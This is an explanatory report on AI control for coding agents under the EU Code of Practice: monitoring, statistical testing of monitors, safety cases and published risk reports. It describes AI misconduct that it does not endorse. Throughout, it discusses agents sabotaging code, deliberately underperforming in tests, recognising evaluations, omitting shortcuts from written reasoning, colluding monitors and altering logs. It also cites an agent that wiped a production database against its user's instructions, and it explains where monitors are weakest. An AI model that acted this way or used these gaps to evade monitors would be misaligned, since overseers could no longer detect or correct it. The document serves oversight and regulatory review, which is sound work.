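By 2025, leading developers normally had a written safety policy. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. In 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, assessed these twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria, which covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the process. They judged each document by what it commits the company to do. This test is stricter than the one used in the comparison with the March draft, which looked for passages that match the Code, because a company can discuss a safeguard at length without promising to use it.

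The Code roughly shows which control measures were established in mid-2025. Its default techniques include encryption, access management, sandboxes and intrusion detection, but it lists defences against subversion only as emerging measures. This suggests that many measures specific to misaligned models were not yet established, although limiting access and protecting weights were already familiar practices.

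The largest change since then is in monitoring. OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents in March 2026 and all internal tool use in November. Company documents once described intentions, but OpenAI now describes a working system, including its layers, costs and response times. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* emphasizes containment during research, close monitoring when employees use a model, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. These are the company's own descriptions, and it published most of them after a serious failure, when it had strong reason to show improvement.

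Other companies may not draw the same conclusions. The Next Web reports that Anthropic did not think it needed to slow down when OpenAI did. This could mean that Anthropic's safeguards were already better, that its models posed less risk, or that it judged a similar risk differently. Outsiders can't tell which from a statement about pace. One company's practice is also not yet best practice in the Code's sense, although it may well count as the state of the art.

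OpenAI has also separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that come under the AI Act, while the older Preparedness Framework still defines the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the newer one depends on legal thresholds for computing power. An official who wants to rely on a particular safeguard, such as monitoring of internal agents, should check which document contains it. If the safeguard appears only in the voluntary framework, OpenAI could argue that it is free to drop it.

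### What is worth its cost for the coding agent

The right mix of control measures depends on what the agent could do if its aims were bad. In the table, low capability means the model can finish short tasks but could not plausibly carry out sabotage and hide it. High capability means something like METR's sabotage tier.

| Measure | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access | Worth it: ordinary permissions and a separate test environment | Worth it: access for one task at a time, and no access to monitoring or security systems |
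| Protecting the weights | Worth it against thieves, unless a better model is free to download | Worth it in full |
| Monitoring | Complete logs, with automated review of a sample and of risky actions | Review of every session, and live review where harm could be quick |
| Approval | The code review that engineers do anyway | Independent approval of consequential actions |
| Response | Change history, backups and separate keys for each agent | The same, plus automatic pauses and a halt if monitoring fails |

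A company would want most of the measures in the left-hand column even if every model were perfectly aligned, because weak agents make many mistakes. The agent that wiped a production database against its user's instructions shows that a mistake can do serious damage if the permissions allow it. At this level, a company can reasonably skip the expensive measures, such as reviewing every session with a second model or keeping a security team on call for agent alerts. Complete logs are still worth keeping because they are cheap and the company cannot create them after it discovers a problem.

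At high capability, both the amount of each measure and the balance between them change. If OpenAI's forecast is right, reading the agent's reasoning becomes less reliable. Human approval becomes harder because the agent may write code that its reviewers cannot fully follow. The company can ask for smaller changes with explanations and tests, but this loses some of the speed that made the agent attractive. Limits on access and the ability to halt quickly depend less on anyone understanding the model, so they should get a larger share of the budget than at low capability.

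The Code permits this kind of staging. Signatories may introduce security measures as a model's capabilities grow, and their assessment and mitigation effort should be proportionate to the risk. The danger is that measures will come too late. Monitoring takes time to build and adjust, and OpenAI's estimate about July concerns a system that was not running when the company needed it. A provider should have the measures in the right-hand column working before a model reaches that level, and the July incident suggests that the companies with the most capable models already need them.

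### Why open-weight release removes most of these options

Once a provider releases an open-weight model by letting anyone download its weights, other people can run it on their own machines. The provider cannot restrict what the model can access there, monitor its activity, approve its requests or shut it down. The provider can publish a corrected version or change the licence, but it cannot make anyone delete the old copy. Protecting the weights no longer has any purpose, and the Code's security commitment ends once they are public.

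Several of the Code's safeguards remain available, nearly all of them before release. The provider can filter the training data, train the model to behave safely, or delay publishing the weights while monitoring how people use the model through a controlled service. It can also offer tools that help others run the model safely. Safety training is less dependable here than for a closed model, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model. Measure 5.1 therefore requires the provider to consider how it intends to distribute the model when it chooses safeguards.

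The provider must still carry out post-market monitoring, but from outside the systems where the model runs. It can watch public forums, software repositories and known malware, support independent research and collect incident reports. These methods may reveal a pattern of misuse, but they are unlikely to reveal that a misaligned agent has secretly planted a flaw in the software of a company the provider doesn't know about.

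Openness also helps oversight. Independent researchers can examine the weights and read reasoning that a closed provider might hide, and the Code accepts publication of the weights as one way to give evaluators access. The company that downloads the model can also apply control itself. If it builds a coding agent, it can restrict the agent's access, monitor its sessions, require approval and shut it down, as the original provider can for the agents it runs in-house. Open release therefore moves most control from one provider with a legal duty under Article 55 to many users, who may lack the money, the skill or the obligation to exercise it.

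Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it cannot restrict the model if its risk estimate turns out to be wrong, as it could with a closed model. The estimate therefore has to be right on the day of release and stay right as other people add tools and training that the provider did not foresee. The safety margin should be larger than for a closed model, and for a model in the sabotage tier, it is hard to see what evidence available today would justify publishing the weights.

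## Testing whether the measures work

The usual way to measure how often a monitor or an approval step fails is to attack it on purpose. Testers plant harmful changes in a copy of the company's environment, or instruct a model to attempt them there, and count how many get through. They don't need to establish whether the agent is misaligned, because they supply the harmful goal themselves. The weakness of this method is that their attempts may not resemble the ones a misaligned agent would make.

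### What the Code requires of a test

Appendix 3.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to test their safeguards more thoroughly the more the safety decision depends on them. If the coding agent is too weak to do serious damage, the decision depends mainly on that weakness, and a modest check of the monitor is enough. But the monitor needs very thorough testing if the agent could plausibly sabotage the company and the provider goes ahead only because the monitor reviews every session.

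Signatories must take into account how far the safeguards work as planned, how far anything has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Like Measure 5.1, the appendix gives only human attacks as examples, but it also mentions subversion, so it is hard to argue that it excludes attacks by the model itself.

The tests must also meet three standards of scientific quality:

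| Standard | Meaning in the Code | What a provider could show for the coding agent's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test | A large enough sample, repeated runs under varied conditions, and test cases that the monitor's developers had not already used |
| External validity | The result is a suitable guide to behaviour outside the test | A varied set of tasks, and a record of how the test environment differs from the real codebase |
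| Reproducibility | Other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | A repeat by an outside team, or test data and code released securely to the AI Office |

A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. miclchen describes an exercise in which an agent tried to slip sabotage into changes to OpenAI's code, and the company's latest monitor caught every attempt. OpenAI called the task "unrealistically easy for the monitor in many ways". The perfect score may be accurate for that exercise, but it is a poor guide to how well the monitor would catch a real attempt.

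The Code also requires that the people running the evaluations have relevant expertise, enough computing power to repeat their runs, and adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. It considers at least 20 business days appropriate for this work for most risks and methods. In its Model Report, the provider must describe how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples can show an official what the test looked like but are far too few to check a failure rate, so the AI Office can ask for more.

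These standards apply to the full risk assessment but not to the lighter tests that a signatory runs between full assessments. Those tests may be the only ones an unreleased internal agent gets. The Code also sets no minimum number of attempts for any test, so the provider has to work out how many it needs from the failure rate it wants to rule out.

### How many attempts a rare failure needs

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and the safeguards stop all of them. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, each attempt would have a 99% chance of failing, and the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A clean run of 300 therefore supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit p after n clean attempts is the solution of

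(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is close to 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attempts, with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

The provider that needed to prevent 99% of cases would therefore need about 300 attempts without a miss. If it had underestimated the starting risk tenfold and needed to prevent 99.9%, it would need about 3,000. One miss in 300 attempts would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 1.6%. To bring that limit back to 1%, the provider would need roughly 475 attempts in total with one miss, or 630 with two.

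The rule only works if the attempts are independent. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scenarios, each in ten versions. If the monitor catches the first version of a scenario, it will probably catch the other nine, so the 300 attempts provide little more information than 30 independent ones, and the limit is closer to 10%. Testers can easily make this mistake now that a model can produce hundreds of variations in minutes.

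The attempts also have to be representative, which is hard to define for control because a misaligned agent may choose its moment and method rather than fail at some average rate like a machine part. Suppose the testers spread their attempts evenly over ten kinds of sabotage, and the monitor catches everything in nine kinds but only half of the tenth, for an overall miss rate of 5%. An agent that found the gap could use it every time, and half of its attempts would succeed. A provider should therefore report the miss rate for its worst category as well as the average. This takes a lot of testing, because a limit of 1% for each of ten categories requires 3,000 attempts without a miss.

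*CTRL-ALT-DECEIT*, a study cited by miclchen, found that deliberately poor work by a model was much harder to detect than code sabotage. A company that tested only for code sabotage would therefore learn little about whether its agent was deliberately doing poor safety research.

Selective reporting can also make a good result misleading. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of its monitor, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and tests each on a separate set of 300 attempts. There is about a 63% chance that at least one version will catch every attempt, and the company will want to report that version. The same problem arises when a test exposes a weakness, engineers fix it, and the monitor then passes the same 300 cases. The second result mainly shows that the engineers fixed the cases they had seen. The company needs to test the monitor on new attempts that nobody used to improve it.

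### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the monitor and the reviewer who approves changes each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their failures are independent, the reviewer misses one in ten of the changes that the monitor missed, and together they miss 1%. If they fail on exactly the same changes, they miss 10% together, and the second safeguard adds nothing. The combined rate is

miss rate of the monitor × share of the monitor's misses that the reviewer also misses

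Testing each safeguard separately cannot distinguish between these cases, because each catches 90% of attempts either way. The provider has to run the same attempts through both and count how many get past both. In 300 attempts, the monitor would miss about 30. If the reviewer also missed three of those, the combined miss rate would be 1%, as expected if the two safeguards fail independently, but if it missed 25, the rate would be over 8%.

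Thirty cases is a small sample, though. With three joint misses in 300 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the combined miss rate is still about 2.6%. To show a rate below 1%, a provider has to test the whole set of safeguards together on enough attempts, rather than multiply two rough estimates.

There are good reasons to expect overlap. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a blog post from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that it is typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. Two models trained on similar data may miss the same things. If they are copies of the same model, a misaligned agent's monitor may also be misaligned and let the agent's actions pass. miclchen reports that critics raised this concern about OpenAI, whose monitor in March 2026 came from the same family of models as the agents it watched. OpenAI replied that it reviewed every session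 several times with different monitors, including older models, and that it needed to do more to measure collusion. Using older models is sensible, but showing how much it helps would require measuring the overlap.

Testing the whole set of safeguards together also shows whether anyone acts on an alert. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an incident in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after the review began. This would count as a success in a test of detection, but whether the safeguards prevented harm would depend on what the agent could do in those 2.5 hours. Testers should therefore record when the agent stopped as well as when the monitor flagged it.

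### The cost of false alarms

Any miss rate needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate measured at the same monitor setting, because a monitor can miss nothing by flagging every session, which would make it useless.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many alerts when a company has many agents. With 10 million harmless sessions, a rate of 0.01% gives 1,000 false alerts. If each takes ten minutes to review, that is about 167 hours of work, which is manageable over a month but more than a single reviewer could do in a day. The alert figures OpenAI published in March 2026 suggest that a rate this low is achievable.

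The larger difficulty is that nearly all the alerts are false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 further sessions are harmful and the monitor flags 18 of them. Reviewers then see about 55 false alarms for each real one. If they get used to dismissing alerts and wrongly close one real case in five, the system as a whole misses 28% of the harmful sessions, although the monitor alone misses only 10%. A realistic test therefore has the usual reviewers handle planted cases mixed in with ordinary alerts, without knowing which day the test is.

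The company could make the monitor more sensitive. If it then caught 19 of the 20 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, catching that one extra case would add 9,000 alerts and 1,500 hours of review. According to miclchen, OpenAI made the opposite choice for its code-checking tool, accepting more missed problems in return for fewer false alarms because developers bypass noisy tools. That is reasonable for catching ordinary bugs. For an agent that could do catastrophic harm, the company might do better to pay for the extra reviewers, or to have another automated check sort the alerts first.

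Reviewers can identify false alarms by reading the flagged sessions, but missed cases stay among the sessions that nobody flagged. Reading a random sample of those sessions can find common faults but will often miss rare ones. In the example, two harmful sessions remain among nearly 10 million, so a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 in 500 chance of finding either one. Providers therefore need planted attempts, where they know the right answer in advance.

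Comparing a monitor's flags with reports from another source is an easier check, but a weak one. miclchen notes that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported. Employees tend to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which monitors also catch most easily. If both miss subtle sabotage, their agreement doesn't show how much of it there is.

### Tests that a model can recognise

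Everything so far assumes that the model tries as hard in the test as it would in a real attack. When testers instruct the coding agent to attack the safeguards, a misaligned agent may have a reason to do it badly, because a poor attempt makes the monitor look more effective than it is.

An agent that deliberately underperforms can make these statistics misleading. Suppose the monitor misses 1.5% of full-effort attempts. It would have only about a 1% chance of catching all of 300 such attempts. If the agent deliberately bungled two-thirds of its attempts, and the monitor caught all of those, the observed miss rate would fall to 0.5% and the chance of catching all 300 would rise to about 22%. More attempts of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

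Models can suspect that they are being tested. miclchen cites Apollo Research's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said so in 58% of Apollo's test scenarios. Models can also suspect a test when there is none. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 predicted that they might be in a test in 10% and 4% of ordinary conversations, respectively. These figures come from different models and settings, so comparing them does not show how well any one model can tell a test from ordinary use. They also count only what the models expressed, and a model could recognise a test without showing it.

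Models seem to behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. miclchen reports that GLM-5, an open-weight model, misbehaved significantly less often when it mentioned that it might be in a test. This proves little by itself, since artificial scenarios could cause both the suspicion and the good behaviour. But Anthropic has found that suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested can increase its misbehaviour. This is better evidence because the experimenters changed the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

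In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that a model that can tell alignment training apart from training on tasks can learn to follow safety rules only in alignment training. Such a model might explain the rules perfectly when asked but ignore them in the middle of a task. The paper analyzes incentives and does not measure how often this happens, but it gives a reason to distrust tests that look like alignment training.

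Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires providers to minimise deception during tests and to give the model at least the tools and software it will have in real use. For the coding agent, this means the provider must test it with its actual permissions and on code of realistic size. A provider can also train a copy of the model specifically to defeat the safeguards, which makes deliberate underperformance harder to sustain but cannot rule it out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both problems are just as relevant to tests of control measures.

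Realistic settings make tests harder for models to detect, but only up to a point. OpenAI has built tests from real conversations with identifying details removed, and according to miclchen, models flag these as possible tests much less often than invented scenarios. The AI Security Institute simulated a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models could not reliably tell the simulation from real use. When asked directly, however, they could still distinguish alignment tests from harmless work by the content of the task. A request to disable a monitor looks suspicious in any codebase, so testers can disguise the setting better than the task.

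Testers can partly avoid this problem with an ordinary engineering method. They replay past sessions with one harmful change inserted by hand and check whether the monitor flags it. The agent cannot underperform in this test because it takes no part in it. However, the test covers only sabotage that people have thought of, and a very capable agent may think of something else.

### Written reasoning as evidence

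*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reported that a monitor could be far more effective at catching o3-mini taking shortcuts in coding tasks when it read the reasoning the model wrote while working, rather than only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o could do this monitoring even though it was weaker than o3-mini. This was encouraging for control because it meant that a company could use a model it trusted to monitor a more capable one it didn't trust.

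Developers could then penalise the model whenever its reasoning reveals a shortcut. The same paper found that this could produce more capable and better-aligned agents when the optimisation was light. But the model may learn to stop writing about shortcuts while still taking them.

Google has described a case where this seems to have happened by accident. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full report:

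| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention in the reasoning | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only what the model wrote would have concluded that it was improving. If the run began with 1,000 shortcuts, 112 of them silent, and the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, it ended with about 1,260, of which about 459 were silent, roughly four times as many as at the start. This estimate is rough because it combines two different measures, but the number of silent shortcuts clearly rose.

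Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. That makes the penalty the likely cause, and it supports Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. But the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and taking a shortcut in a coding task is much less serious than sabotage.

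A monitor that reads only the model's reasoning can't catch shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention. It would have missed at least 11.2% of shortcuts at the start of Google's run and at least 36.4% at the end, far too many to meet a 99% target. But the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts after that pressure, so the monitor would have remained useful as one safeguard among several.

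A provider can therefore treat incriminating reasoning as good evidence of a problem and innocent reasoning as weak evidence that there is none. If the coding agent writes that it will hide a change from its reviewer, the company should act. If it writes only about the bug it is fixing, it may still have had another plan that it did not write down. Innocent reasoning is weaker evidence the more often the model misbehaves without writing about it, and the provider can estimate how often this happens only with a test that detects misbehaviour without relying on the written reasoning.

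That silent rate varies between models and may be rising. miclchen reports that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a covert task in its reasoning in 26% of Anthropic's tests, compared with 74% for earlier models. More broadly, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on the AI Security Institute's own testing, that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

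Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough to preserve it. Baum considers an agent that earns reward for finishing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. If breaking a rule gains 10 points and getting caught loses 40, the agent gains on average by breaking it whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in four. Baum argues that training can then also favour motivated reasoning, in which the model convinces itself that the violation is justified, even though nobody scores what it writes. In Google's comparison run, the model mentioned shortcuts no less often, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure would not detect a model that sincerely writes a bad justification.

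Monitors can also use evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies shortcuts, and probes that detect it in real time. For the coding agent, the most informative test would use shortcuts that never appear in the reasoning, because it would show whether the probe catches what the reasoning monitor misses.

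The records also need protection. Rein observes that current models are still relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour and have left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs. Rein nonetheless recommends treating everything an agent produces as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display it as security-critical. A test that counts misses from the log is unreliable if the agent can alter the log, so testers should keep their own record of what they planted.

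### How long a result stays valid

A test covers only one version of a model and one version of its safeguards. Signatories to the Code are asked to consider how likely their safeguards are to become more or less effective, and with current models their effectiveness changes fast. By early 2026, according to miclchen, the length of task that the best models could complete half the time was doubling about every four months, a pace that would make it eight times longer in a year. When a company tests its monitor, an agent might only be able to plant a flaw in a single change. Later it might be able to spread a flaw across dozens of innocent-looking changes, which the test didn't cover.

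Training can improve an agent's ability to evade its monitor, so improving the monitor may not be enough. Baum concludes that under current methods more training can reduce safety. The effect is likely to be strongest when the monitor's alerts feed into the agent's training, so a provider should not use that same monitor to judge whether the agent is safe. According to miclchen, Anthropic avoids training models directly against the monitoring and code-review systems that it uses in safety assessments.

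Some weaknesses become apparent only when someone invents a way to measure them. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the relevant benchmark did not exist. A provider that relied on reading the model's reasoning could have followed the best practice of the time and still trusted the monitor too much. When a new test appears, providers should therefore run it on models already in use as well as on the next one.

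Outside testers can also find what a company's own staff have overlooked. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week exercise with deep access to the company's code, documents and staff. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, and that METR has not evaluated this claim. A patch changes the safeguard, so the old test result no longer applies and the company needs to test again, even if the patch works.

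Repeating the full test, with its thousands of attempts, after every small update would be wasteful. A provider could instead run a small fixed set of attempts after each update to catch obvious failures, and repeat the full test with fresh attempts when the agent's model, its permissions or the monitor changes substantially. Passing the small set, however many times, cannot show that the monitor's miss rate is low.

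### What to ask of a test result

Suppose a provider reports that its monitor "caught every attempt". A reviewer should ask:

- How many genuinely different attempts did the testers make, and what miss rate does that number rule out?
- Had anyone used the same attempts to improve the safeguards, and did the company run other tests that it left out?
- Which kind of attempt came closest to succeeding?
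- Did the safeguards run together as they do in real use, and did they stop the agent in time?
- How many false alarms came with this catch rate, and who reads them?
- What did the testers do to find out whether the model recognised the test or held back?
- How well does the monitor do on misbehaviour that the model never mentions in its reasoning?
- What has changed in the model, its permissions or the safeguards since the test?

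## Making and reviewing the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable. In it, the provider explains why a miss rate makes the model safe enough to use, which a regulator can't easily judge from the rate alone. Signatories of the Code include their safety case in the Model Report. Setting out the argument step by step makes it easier to find the step most likely to be wrong.

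### Three kinds of argument

A provider can argue that its model cannot cause serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not attempt it. miclchen, who takes the classification from Clymer and colleagues, calls these inability, control and alignment arguments.

An inability argument needs three premises: the harm requires a certain ability, the model did not show that ability in tests, and the tests brought out everything the model can do. It is the simplest argument because it makes no claim about the model's aims. METR relied mainly on inability when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. That was well short of what a model would need to automate AI research or survive outside the company's control. But the argument weakens quickly as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6, released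 in February 2026, reached 12 hours on the same measure.

In a control argument, the provider accepts that the model may be able and willing to do harm. The provider must show that every serious route to harm passes through a safeguard, that the safeguards work against a model trying to defeat them, and that somebody responds in time. The argument fails if there is a route nobody thought of, or if the model is better at evasion than the testers were.

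An alignment argument assumes that the model has no aims that would lead it to attempt serious harm, that its behaviour in tests is a fair guide to its aims, and that those aims stay the same in untested situations. A provider that could establish all this would have little need for control, but the methods for doing so are the least mature of the three.

The arguments a safety case relies on change as models improve. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes sabotage with catastrophic consequences as very unlikely at one extreme, where models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review everything they produce. At the other extreme, where models routinely carry out major technical work with as little oversight as senior staff, such sabotage is "highly plausible", and its likelihood depends on the models' goals and on how well people monitor them. For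 a coding agent that fixes small bugs, the provider needs little more than an inability argument. Once the agent can rewrite the training software over several days, the provider has to rely on control. More capable agents are also better at getting past their monitors, so the provider could eventually have to rely on alignment, for which it has the weakest evidence.

Most real safety cases combine the arguments, which may make them look stronger than they are. A good result in an alignment test is weak evidence unless the model is unable to fake it, so an alignment argument usually includes an inability premise. If that premise is false, the monitor's clean record may not be evidence of safety either.

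### A control argument for the coding agent

Suppose, using the same invented figures as before, that the provider accepts a yearly risk of serious harm of at most 1 in 10,000 and applies a fivefold safety margin. It could then argue as follows.

| | Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without safeguards, the chance that the agent causes serious harm is at most 1 in 500 a year | Capability tests, incident records and expert estimates, with their range |
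| 2 | The agent could cause such harm only by changing security-critical code, tampering with training, copying out the weights or disabling its monitor | A written list of routes to harm that outsiders have tried to extend |
| 3 | Each of these routes passes through monitoring or approval | A map of the agent's permissions, and the share of sessions that no monitor covers |
| 4 | The safeguards recognise at least 99.5% of harmful attempts | Planted attempts run through all the safeguards together, with the result for the worst category |
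| 5 | Staff or software stop at least 99.5% of recognised attempts before the harm occurs | Timed drills, including some at night |
| 6 | A misaligned agent's attempts would be no harder to stop than the testers' | Attempts by a copy trained to defeat the safeguards, and checks for deliberate underperformance |
| 7 | Nothing important has changed since the tests | A log of changes to the model, its permissions and the safeguards |
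| | **Conclusion:** the yearly risk is at most about 1 in 50,000, which is within the limit and the margin | |

Recognising 99.5% of attempts and stopping 99.5% of those prevents about 99% of all attempts. The remaining 1% of 1 in 500 is 1 in 50,000.

The argument depends on alignment as well as control, because the 1 in 500 figure is based on the assumption that the agent is probably aligned. If the starting figure were the earlier 1 in 20 for a misaligned agent, the same safeguards would leave a risk of 1 in 2,000, five times the limit.

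All seven premises also have to be true. If the provider were 95% confident in each, and its doubts were unrelated, it could be only about 70% confident in the whole set. If any premise is false, the argument no longer shows that the risk is acceptable, though disaster would not necessarily follow. The most doubtful premise is probably that a misaligned agent would be no harder to stop than the testers, since nobody has a sample of real attempts by misaligned agents to compare with the testers' attempts. A reviewer with only one day should spend most of it on that premise and on the list of routes to harm.

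### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the coding agent, one such condition was a starting risk above 1 in 100. Others might be that:

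- the safeguards miss more than 1% of a fresh set of planted attempts;
- the agent gains permission to change the monitoring software;
- the agent's written reasoning becomes too terse for the monitor to follow.

A condition is only useful if the company would notice when it was met. "The agent becomes misaligned" would be accurate but pointless, because the company might never find out.

Under Measure 7.3, the provider supplies the supporting evidence, including its scenarios and estimates, all relevant test results, and its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into their systems. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model, meaning one whose abilities testers have brought out as far as they can. For control, this comparison may be the most informative entry in the document. In the example, the risk is 1 in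 50,000 with safeguards and 1 in 500 for the fully elicited model, so an official can see that the case depends heavily on the safeguards.

The provider must then describe the limitations of its safety mitigations. An honest description would include how often the agent's monitor misses misbehaviour that never appears in the written reasoning, and how often human reviewers can't fully follow the code they approve. Disclosing these limitations makes the safety case more credible, because it shows which weaknesses the safety margin has to cover.

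The signatory sends the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, as long as the signatory promptly sends an interim version that gives its reasons for proceeding. Officials may therefore not see the full safety case until three weeks after release. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

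A signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include new tools for the model, better test methods, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model". The similar model can belong to another company, so a competitor with comparable agents might have had to update its own report after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Signatories also send an update at least every six months for their most capable models on the market unless, for example, the model's abilities, tendencies and access have not changed.

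### The rules on independent external evaluation

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires qualified outsiders to test the model, with two exceptions. One applies when the provider has searched for an evaluator and failed to find one. The other exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To use this second exception, a provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario, show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of the coding model could qualify, but it should not if the company also gives it wider access, since access counts as a relevant difference.

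Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. To count as independent, they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The definition doesn't specify whether a fee creates financial dependence. A single paid test probably does not, but a small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting the standard.

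The provider includes any available external reports in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why it chose the evaluators. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and the provider does not have to endorse those findings. If no external evaluator took part, the provider must justify relying on one of the exceptions.

These rules cover tests of the model, which can include tests of its safeguards. They do not expressly require an outsider to read the whole safety case and judge whether its conclusion follows. An evaluator could accurately report that the monitor caught 300 planted attempts and never learn that the agent could bypass the monitor.

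### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic has published some of the fullest safety cases about misalignment. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that misaligned autonomous actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. In February 2026, Anthropic gave the risk of sabotage by its models almost the same rating. In August it raised the rating for misalignment to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

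These documents are not Model Reports, and Anthropic wrote in February that it had not designed them to meet regulatory requirements comprehensively. They are broader than Model Reports in one respect, because they cover all the company's models, including those it uses only internally. The August edition dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall.

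In February, Anthropic based its argument mainly on the model's own goals and abilities. Its experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6, its alignment tests found none, and it judged the model unable to undermine those tests. It added that the model had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down and to complete long software projects. These arguments took up about 17 pages and the safeguards four, while another 14 pages considered both for each route to harm. Page counts are a crude guide to weight, but they suggest that safeguards came second in the February edition, whereas miclchen describes Anthropic's sabotage reports as relying heavily on control arguments.

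The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the weighting clearer. It separates known misalignment from misalignment Anthropic might have missed, and divides the latter into a kind that appears only in certain contexts and a severe kind that runs throughout the model's behaviour.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the model | Chance that safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm |
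|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe, in certain contexts | Expected harm is low | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | "Somewhat likely" |

The last row describes the situation that control is meant for. Anthropic was least confident in its safeguards for this situation and spent less than a page on them. Instead, it relied mostly on the alignment argument that such a model was very unlikely to exist, which may well be right.

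Where Anthropic did rely on safeguards, it argued in part that a model inclined to do harm would probably try many times, often where monitors could see it, so the monitors would catch at least one attempt and staff would then deal with the problem. If each attempt had a 50% chance of detection, ten independent attempts would give a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. But a model that tried only once would go undetected half the time. The argument also works only for reversible harm, because catching the tenth attempt is little help if the third one copied the weights out of the company. Anthropic therefore argued the case for irreversible harm separately.

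Much of the August argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If they did have them, clean test results and an absence of monitor alerts would both be much weaker evidence. Anthropic listed this among its limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

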